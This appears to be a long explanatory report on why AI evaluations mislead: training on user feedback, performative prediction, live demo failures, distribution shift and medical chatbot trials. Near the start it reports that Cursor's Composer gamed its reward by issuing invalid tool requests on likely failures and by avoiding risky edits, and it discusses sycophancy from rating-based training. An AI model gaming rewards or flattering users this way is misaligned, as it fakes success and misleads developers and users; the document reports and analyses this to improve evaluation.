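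In A/B tests of Cursor's Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The edit and follow-up measures are also close to what the training rewards, so gains on them are weaker evidence of better code than equal gains on an independent measure.

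Composer learned at least two ways to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

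Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but harder to hide, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code that fails when run, but less convincing for a security flaw, which can stay in a program for years while the edit that introduced it still counts as a success.

Frequent releases also leave little time to test each version. If the shop updated its assistant every five hours instead of every week, the lowest serious failure rate it could demonstrate would rise from about one in 117,000 to about one in 3,500.

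### When the model changes its own training data

A deployed model can change the data that developers collect to train the next version. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts the borrower will default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the bank's new data seem to confirm its prediction.

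As before, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on an example z. What matters to the developer is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about, called the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary retraining does not minimise this quantity. It takes the data produced by the current model, θₜ, and finds the model that fits them best:

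θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

Retraining may never reach a stable point. Suppose a navigation app learns that road A was empty yesterday and sends everyone there. Today's data show that road B was empty, so tomorrow it sends everyone to B, and it goes on switching. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and

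ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.75, less than 6% of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

A stable point can still be a bad one. Suppose the shop's assistant puts effort h, between 0 and 1, into hard questions, and z measures how many hard questions customers ask. The shop's net benefit is hz − h²/2, because effort helps only when customers ask hard questions, and it costs money. Customers ask more hard questions when they get more help, with z = 0.75h.

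At full effort, z is 0.75 and the benefit is 0.25. Retraining treats the number of hard questions as fixed, so it lowers effort to 0.75, the best level for z = 0.75. Customers then ask fewer hard questions, and the next round cuts effort to 0.56. Over these two rounds, the benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and then to 0.08. Eventually the assistant puts no effort into hard questions and customers ask none. This stable point has a benefit of zero, the worst possible result. The condition for convergence holds throughout, since ε is 0.75 and both γ and β are 1.

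The example adapts a proof from *Outside the Echo Chamber* by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), who compare a stable model to a person whose ideas find approval only inside an echo chamber. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable points lie close to the best model when the data respond only weakly to the model, but their limit on the distance is too loose to help here. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to different models and then choosing a model with that response in mind. The shop would do this by giving random groups of customers different amounts of help for long enough to see how their questions change.

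Large language models do not have a bowl-shaped loss, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. So the theory cannot predict where a chatbot trained on ratings will end up, but it does explain why steady ratings after several rounds of training do not prove quality. If customers who dislike flattery leave, the ratings of those who remain may give the developer no reason to change anything.

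### The case for training on feedback, and its safeguards

Developers have good reasons to train on feedback despite these risks. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may not want what its users want. Simulated users are imperfect too, and Cursor avoids their errors by learning from real programmers. Feedback can also help with testing. The Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that the model had not been used to train. Meta could therefore predict before release whether users would react better or worse, but not whether the answers were more accurate. The case for training on feedback is strongest for work such as coding, where users can often check the result quickly.

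Delayed outcomes can correct some of the bias in immediate ratings. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The shop could wait three weeks and reward an answer about refunds only if it turned out to be correct, which would put the plain answer ahead, 90% to 75%. Whether customers come back is a poorer measure, because flattery may also bring them back. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more Love reactions were more likely to be active in their second week, but they warn that long-term behaviour is much harder to predict from individual responses. Waiting three weeks would also make five-hour updates impossible.

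Independent checks should measure something that the training does not reward, and preferably not rely on the same users. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. At the shop, staff who know the refund rules could grade a random sample of answers. For personal advice, Zhang and colleagues' test is a useful example because it includes requests for honesty and uses cases where other people have already judged who was at fault. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations of the kind used in training, since public benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

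Developers can also limit how much ratings count. Meta's middle version kept most of its helpfulness, and Han and colleagues suggest going further by rewarding a predicted Love reaction only when the helpfulness score is already high. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* discusses penalising agreement directly, which requires a reliable way to detect it. The penalty would also have to exempt agreement with customers who are right, or the assistant might learn to contradict them.

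The safe weight for ratings depends on how good the other signals are. In the refund example, the limit on that weight was 60% because the shop could measure accuracy perfectly. If its checker caught only a third of wrong answers, the apparent gap in accuracy between plain and agreeable answers would shrink from 15 points to 5. Training would then favour the agreeable answer once approval had more than a third of the weight.

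## Why do systems that worked in rehearsal fail at demonstrations?

Suppose the online shop's staff rehearse a refund request three times before showing their assistant to investors. The request works every time in rehearsal but fails in front of the investors. The assistant may fail on some share of attempts and have happened to fail on this one, or something at the event may have been different from the rehearsals. More rehearsals would help the shop discover a high failure rate, but not a problem that occurs only when the room is full.

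### Chance

If the assistant succeeds on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will pass three rehearsals in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³). Passing them does not improve the assistant, so the live attempt still has a 20% chance of failing. If staff rehearse ten different requests, each with an 80% success rate, about five will pass all three rehearsals. Whichever of those five they choose for the event will still have a 20% chance of failing.

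A long task can fail often even when each of its steps rarely fails. If a task has twelve steps that each work 98% of the time, all twelve work only 78% of the time (0.98¹²). For the whole task to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.6% of the time. An agent that notices a failed step and repeats it can do better.

Researchers use two measures to separate what a system can do from what it does every time. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

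pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time, the two soon move far apart.

| Tries | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate these figures from a limited number of tries. If c of n tries succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents in simulations, applies this to an agent that succeeded on 8 of 10 tries and estimates a 2.2% chance that eight users would all have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is about 17%. The estimate is right on average, but with only ten tries it jumps from 2.2% after eight successes to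 20% after nine and 100% after ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that ten successes out of ten do not prove that the true success rate is 100%.

A rehearsal predicts the live result better when the assistant fails on the same tasks each time. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, rehearsing a task once is enough to predict what will happen on stage. If it instead has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, one rehearsal predicts very little.

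Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash tried one group of 48 tasks three times each. It completed 26 tasks at least once but only 15 every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would probably have completed at most one on all three tries, so it must have been dependable on some tasks. On the other 11, it could have passed a rehearsal and then failed at the demonstration. Coding agents' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly fell by a factor of two to three when all three tries had to succeed instead of one.

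### Small changes to an easy question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions described earlier, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a group of four variants had to be right. Their scores on the stricter measure ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues found that, across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

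The variants changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the logic and difficulty the same. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one of them and got the other three right every time. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions.

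A presenter can rehearse a question successfully, change one detail on the day and get a wrong answer. Repeating the exact wording is safer with some models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries at the same question, and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times.

Settings also affect reliability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its accuracy on a single try fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. If a company demonstrates a model at high effort and sells it at low effort, customers may notice much more inconsistency than they would expect from the single-try scores.

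### Meta's smart glasses

On September 17, 2025, two features of Meta's smart glasses failed on stage at the company's Connect conference. One was Live AI, which lets the wearer talk to an AI assistant while the glasses send it a continuous view of what the wearer sees. The chef Jack Mancuso asked how to start making a steak sauce. The assistant kept replying that he had already combined the base ingredients, although he had not started. Lutz (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* that Mancuso and Meta's chief executive blamed the Wi-Fi.

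Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* and several other outlets reported. When Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", the venue's loudspeakers carried the command through the building and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses there. Meta had sent Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but TechRadar quotes Bosworth as saying it did so for everyone on the building's wireless access points. The audience's glasses therefore overloaded the server Mancuso's pair depended on. The rehearsal went smoothly because far fewer glasses were present.

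Suppose the server could handle 50 pairs of glasses at once. Every rehearsal with 20 pairs in the room would succeed, no matter how many Meta held, but a demonstration with 500 pairs would fail however reliable the assistant normally was. To find the fault, Meta needed to rehearse with a full hall or simulate that much traffic.

Bosworth called this a "demo fail, not a product fail", according to Futurism. That is fair for the server, because customers' requests do not normally go to a development server, but the voice command is part of the product. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) notes that Alexa, Google and Siri can restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, and that Meta's assistant could not. A stranger's command could therefore start someone's glasses in any room, though it would rarely overload a server.

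Overload also does not explain the wrong answers. An overloaded server would probably respond slowly or not at all, but this assistant repeatedly gave a fluent but false reply. UploadVR suggests that the server may have returned stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration, but has no direct evidence for either. The assistant may also have misread the ingredients on the counter, which could happen on any server.

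The other failure had a separate cause. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried four times to answer a video call from Bosworth on another model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display. Bosworth said the display had gone to sleep at the moment the call came in, which set off a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the exact timing of two events. The bug blocked that call and the ones after it. Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing the bug, and reviewers had used the feature successfully. Meta has since fixed the bug.

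Nothing in Bosworth's account links this bug to the audience, so it looks like bad luck. A hundred successful calls are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the bound given earlier. But the four failed attempts were not independent. If calls failed independently 1% of the time, four failures in a row would happen once in 100 million sets of four. Once the bug occurred, retrying could not help, so the formula for at least one success in k tries would have greatly overestimated the chance of success.

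### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that keep working while their users are away, at its DevDay conference in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Live demonstrations there ran into several problems, according to the news agency EFE's *OpenAI presenta a sus agentes Dots entre fallos en vivo* (2026).

The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that in one demonstration, Holly Li of OpenAI asked a Dot nicknamed Dottie for an update on the previous night's user testing. The agent acknowledged the request and then went silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked again, it said it was still checking, and she joked that it was having a slow morning. A Chinese report, IT之家's *尴尬时刻：OpenAI全天候智能体dots首次公开演示卡壳* (2026), instead describes the task as preparing to launch a fictional music app, and adds that Li had to pause the demonstration.

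Neither report gives a cause. The agent may have stalled, or it may have been working normally on a request that takes more than ten seconds. A long silence counts as a failure on stage, but a user who left an agent working overnight would not notice it. A fair test needs a time limit set in advance to suit the intended use.

The journalist Casey Newton tried Dots and called them highly capable, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Among other jobs, his Dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and helped fill in an insurance document. This is better evidence of what Dots can do than ten seconds on stage, but his testing was too limited to show how often they fail.

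### The robot at Computex

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in 2026, Neura Robotics' humanoid robot 4NE-1 walked on stage carrying a new computer for robots made by the chip company Qualcomm. The robot collapsed shortly after an executive took the computer from its tray. Qualcomm stressed to TechRadar that 4NE-1 was not a Qualcomm humanoid, although it ran on a Qualcomm chip (*This hilarious robot collapse*).

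Video of the fall spread in late July, and Qualcomm sent a statement to Tom's Hardware (*Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote*, 2026). The company said a brief communication glitch had triggered a fault and a controlled shutdown. According to Qualcomm, the robot then lowered itself to its knees in a "safe-collapse" sequence, and the safety systems worked as intended. Tom's Hardware describes a sudden, noisy fall that ended in a backbend, and TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) also describes the robot folding backwards. Qualcomm may be right that the shutdown was deliberate, but these descriptions do not fit a robot sinking to its knees.

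Qualcomm did not specify which parts had stopped communicating or whether this had happened in rehearsal. If radio interference in the hall was the cause, the robot failed because conditions had changed, but a loose cable or a rare software bug could have caused the same fall in an empty room. The fault may also have been in Neura's machinery, so the fall is weak evidence about Qualcomm's computer. Even if the shutdown protected people nearby, the robot was unreliable in the engineering sense, because it was supposed to stay standing.

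### What one success or failure can show

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do the task under the conditions on stage, if nobody faked the result or secretly helped. It does not show how often the system succeeds or whether it will work for other users or at other sites. Suppose an investor thinks the shop's assistant is equally likely to have a success rate of 99% or 80%. If the demonstration succeeds, the probability that the rate is 99% rises only from 50% to about 55%. If the demonstration fails instead, that probability falls to about 5%.

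One failure is much stronger evidence than one success, but only for an investor who would have heard about the result either way. People who follow the news hear mostly about failures. If companies give 100 live demonstrations and each has a 1% chance of failing, at least one will probably fail. Anyone who judges the industry by the clip of that failure will underestimate how reliable these systems are.

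A failure is also evidence only about the conditions in which it occurred. Bosworth argued that audiences understand this, since people are not usually in a room with 2,500 or 3,000 radios running at once. His argument defends the overloaded server well, but it applies much less well to the video-call bug, which could have affected a customer alone at home.

### How to report a demonstration

The investors could learn much more from the shop's demonstration if the shop also reported its rehearsals. For example, it might tell them that staff tried 12 kinds of request, chose refunds because they worked best, and then ran the refund request 50 more times, of which the assistant completed 46 without help. The investors could then estimate the assistant's success rate on that request at roughly 81% to 97%. The estimate should exclude the attempts staff used to choose the request, because the best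 of 12 results is probably due partly to luck.

The number of attempts matters most when the shop shows a recording, because an assistant that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one good recording in eight takes. The shop should also disclose any help that staff gave, and count an attempt as a failure if an engineer had to restart the assistant or reword the request. It should describe the conditions, including the version, the settings, the time limit, the network and the number of simultaneous users. If any of these will differ at the live event, the shop should rehearse again under the new conditions.

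Kelly and colleagues report most of this for their test. They give the number of tries and the reasoning effort for each model, rule out outside tools, and disclose how they selected the questions. They count refusals and cut-off answers as failures but publish the scores both ways. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 16 answers right 63.0% of the time under their rule, and would have reached 67.4% if they had counted refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct.

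## Why do laboratory results fail to carry over to new settings?

Suppose another retailer wants to buy the shop's assistant. The assistant did well in the shop's own tests, but it may do worse for the retailer, which sells different goods to different customers. This is a common problem. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets for testing models at new sites, on new devices and in later periods. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) summarize the WILDS finding that accuracy on data like the training data systematically overstated performance under such changes.

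Laboratory results may fail to carry over because the new setting has a different mix of cases or lacks a cue that the system relied on at the test site. The test may also give the same score to a robust model and a fragile one. People may use the system in ways the test didn't cover.

### A different mix of cases

In an earlier example, the shop's assistant lost 14 points of accuracy only because customers asked unusual questions more often. A buyer can predict such a loss by reweighting the test results, but only if the test included every kind of request. Testers often leave out cases that are awkward to use.

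Eye screening is a well-known example. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues tested a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Mukundan and colleagues recount that it closely matched the judgments of eye specialists on existing photographs. In a study published in 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google looked at a system of this kind in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often had to take them in badly lit rooms. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere.

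Suppose a program detects 90% of diseased eyes in readable photographs but can read only 79% of photographs. If disease is equally common in the unreadable ones, the program detects 0.9 × 0.79, or about 71%, of all diseased eyes, and the clinic has to find the rest some other way.

Testers can check whether excluding cases made the test easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) excluded 249 of 2,207 questions because the model had cited too many passages for doctors to read. The model was right on 89.6% of the excluded questions and 86.4% of the others, so excluding them did not raise its score.

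### Cues that hold only at the test site

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Mukundan and colleagues report that the models' performance varied between hospitals and that the models could exploit information specific to a hospital. Such information might come from a printed label on the X-ray or from the contrast a particular scanner produces.

A made-up example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. At hospital A, 40% of the images show pneumonia, and at hospital B, 2% do. A model ignores the lungs and simply gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B. About 95% of the pneumonia cases come from A, but only 38% of the healthy ones do. The model's AUC, or chance of ranking a pneumonia case above a healthy one, is therefore

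(1 + 0.95 − 0.38)/2 ≈ 0.79

At a third hospital, or on images from A alone, its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Randomly splitting the pooled images into training and test sets would not expose the fault, because both sets would contain the same cue. Collecting more images from the same two hospitals would not expose it either.

Robots can depend on familiar cues too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) examines programs that control a robot arm in simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. When testers removed the can, programs still made the grasping motion. When testers moved it, the arm still reached for the can's usual place, and replacing the instruction with meaningless text hardly changed the arm's movements. Objects in the standard test stay close to where they were in training, so a program can succeed without locating them. These examples show that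 a program can pass the standard test while ignoring information it would need elsewhere, although they do not prove that the programs had memorised the tasks.

### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

Two models may get the same test score even if one relies on how the lungs look in a scan and the other on signs of which hospital the scan came from. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not contain enough information to single out the model that will work elsewhere. An incidental choice, such as the random numbers that training starts from, may determine which model the developer gets.

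*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 robot programs, five of which completed at least 97% of the standard tasks. The table shows how often those five succeeded after testers changed conditions such as the objects, the camera view or the robot's starting position.

| Program | Standard test | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
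| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

The programs scored within 1.4 points of each other on the standard test, but up to 17 points apart after the changes. FastWAM ranked second on the standard test and last when the changes came before the task. The programs also had different weaknesses. When the changes affected what the robot could observe before the task, FastWAM succeeded 5.2% of the time and Cosmos Policy 70.8%.

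The five programs have different designs and training, so these results do not isolate the effect of chance during training. A developer has to train the same design many times to measure that effect.

### A test in two mines over nearly three years

Platte and colleagues studied navigation underground, where satellite signals don't reach. They trained neural networks to locate a person from a phone's measurements of the magnetic field, which varies along a tunnel with the surrounding rock. In a former silver mine in Germany, they set up 49 markers, most about 25 metres apart. The network had to identify the section of tunnel and usually the walking direction, which gave 95 possible answers. They repeated the training stages in a former uranium mine, where there were 40 possible answers.

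They tested the networks in stages, each further from the training conditions. The first stage used a random split of the same recordings. The second used a phone that had supplied no training data, and the third used both a new phone and a new person. For the last stage, they returned to the silver mine 34 months later.

The table gives results from the silver mine for 112 designs. Each design is a combination of input and settings, which Platte and colleagues trained separately for each of the first three stages. The score is precision, which is how often a network is right when it names a given place, averaged over all places.

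| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random split of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| New phone | 0.797 |
| New person and new phone | 0.532 |

For the same design, the random split typically overstated precision by 0.14 for a new phone and by 0.41 for a new person.

One cause was overlap between the training and test data. The phones took 50 measurements a second, and a network might read a window of 700 at a time. If each window starts one measurement after the last, neighbouring windows share 699 of their 700 measurements, so a random split puts near copies of most test windows in the training set. When Platte and colleagues started windows 100 measurements apart instead of two, precision on the random split fell by a median of 0.256, partly because the networks had fewer windows to learn from. The shop would make the same mistake if it put messages from one conversation in both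 its training and test sets.

The random split was also a poor guide to which design would do best. Excluding designs whose input was too limited to work under any change, a design's rank on the random split had a correlation of −0.05 with its rank on a new phone and −0.11 with its rank on a new person. The new-phone and new-person ranks had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Among the 83 designs that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with the highest scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person. Platte and colleagues also ranked the eight types of input they had tried. With so few types, the results rule out strong agreement between the random split and the later stages, but not moderate agreement.

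Some designs also used the phone's tilt, which partly explains the reversal. In the uranium mine, adding tilt to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. Tilt probably depends on how a particular person holds a phone, so it helps only when the same people carry the phones.

Chance in training made one design unreliable. Platte and colleagues trained it 77 times on the same data, and 34 of the resulting networks gave the same useless answer every time. The average precision was 0.325, far above the 0.011 expected from guessing, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. Four other designs were much more stable, and networks of the same design mostly had similar scores both before release and after 34 months. In the mines, then, the main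 problem with the random split was that its scores did not separate good designs from bad ones, and luck in training mattered less.

For the last stage, the new person walked through the silver mine twice with a phone model that had not been on sale when the networks were trained. With the best type of input, median precision fell from 0.656 to 0.187. Half of this fall came from the way of scoring. Only 42 of the 95 answers were still possible because part of the mine was closed, and the others automatically scored zero. On the 42 that remained, precision was 0.422, compared with 0.024 for guessing:

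0.422 × 42/95 ≈ 0.187

Changes in the mine's magnetic field account for at most the other half, about 0.23. Some of that may have come from the new phone or from the markers, which the researchers had to put back using old plans. The score of 0.422 also leaves out some errors, which were predictions of places that nobody could reach any more. These made up 18% of predictions with the best type of input and 43% with another.

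Holding out phones and people from training gave a more realistic estimate of performance, but the networks trained for these harder tests did not hold up noticeably better over time than the others. Only two people took part in each mine, so the gap of 0.41 is not an estimate for people in general. The researchers also retested only one mine.

### When people consult a medical chatbot

In many medical tests of language models, the model receives a complete description of a patient and names the illness. Real patients have to decide what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap", because the test begins after someone has turned the patient's story into a medical case.

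*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial of what happens when members of the public supply the medical details. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

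The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than these participants, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

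The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases and did not differ significantly from the control group. This gap is much smaller, but even if every participant had followed the advice the models gave when working alone, more than two in five would have chosen the wrong course of action.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the information got lost.

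| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Making the models better at diagnosis would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

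Some of the first loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not their exact location or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, but a doctor would have asked for those details. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

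The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

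Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success in each scenario was unrelated to people's success at naming conditions and only weakly related to people's success at choosing a course of action. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong.

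Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The scenarios covered common conditions, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones that an internet search would miss. A patient also doesn't need to name an illness to get the right care, so the result for the course of action matters more in practice, although it is less striking.

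### Do newer models do better with users?

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by one of the researchers, says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. One such study compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). GPT-5.5 did best, but all three treated some cases as less urgent than they were. The study's researchers wrote the questions themselves, so it did not test how patients would have used the answers.

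*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Its main finding is that the patient's register, or style of language, did not alter the diagnosis. This suggests that current models are less affected by wording than the one that gave two people opposite advice about a brain haemorrhage. But every message included the patient's complaint and the history of the illness, so the study did not test what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom.

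A chatbot can also ask patients the questions a doctor would. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/n bound, the true rate of conversations needing a stop could still be up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. The results are encouraging for a chatbot that interviews patients under supervision, but they do not show whether patients would do better with the chatbot alone than with an internet search.

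Doctors may benefit more from a model than the public does, because they can judge its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* studied 46 physicians who made 736 decisions about skin conditions. The model improved their accuracy, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

None of these studies compared members of the public using a current model with a control group. A trial listed by Syfrah (NCT07250516) is designed to come closer. It randomly assigns people to use the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compares their decisions with those of doctors and of the model alone. Until such results appear, the 2024 figures can't be taken as the failure rate of today's chatbots. The finding most likely to last is that a model's score on its own can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

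### The evaluation gap

The same problem affects language models in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

Bengio and colleagues point out that some tests are outdated or cover only a narrow set of tasks. They add that models may have seen the test questions in training, and that most developers do not track or disclose this. Other faults appear only in real work. In one study they cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to fix its documentation and formatting before a real project could use it. In another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed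 they were working faster.

An average can also hide large differences between users. In a study of everyday cultural knowledge, models answered 79% of questions about the United States correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so these figures come from older models.

A system can perform better or worse in a new setting than it did in the laboratory. The tissue-image model described earlier did slightly better at one new hospital than on its reference data, and much worse at another. A developer therefore can't correct a laboratory score by subtracting a standard amount, and has to test the system under conditions closer to those in which it will be used.

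### Designing a test for the new setting

The most direct remedy is to test on data that differs from the training data in the ways that real use will. If the shop plans to sell its assistant to other retailers, it should train on requests from some retailers and test on requests from others. If it expects the assistant to last a year without retraining, it should test on a later period than it trained on. Platte and colleagues recommend reporting the score on the random split only as an upper limit on performance.

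The number of sites, people or periods held out matters more than the number of examples from each. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If a developer tests it at m hospitals, the standard error of its average accuracy is at least

8/√m

With four hospitals, the uncertainty in the model's average accuracy is 4 points, even with a million images from each. The developer needs 16 hospitals to halve that uncertainty. Accuracy at any one new hospital could still be 16 points from the average, so a hospital that buys the model should also test it on its own patients.

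A developer should also train the chosen design more than once. By the same calculation as for failure-free testing, a developer who trains 59 copies can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future copies would do at least as well as the worst of them on that test. In the mine study, this would have taken 22 hours on a graphics processor, less than 1% of the study's total computing time. Training 59 copies of a large language model is not feasible, so its developer has to test the one copy that users will get.

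A system that people will use should be tested with people, who should decide for themselves what to tell it. This need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total, not counting the cost of running the study. Simulated users can still find obvious faults cheaply, as Nubank's did, but a developer should check the simulated results against results from real users before relying on them.

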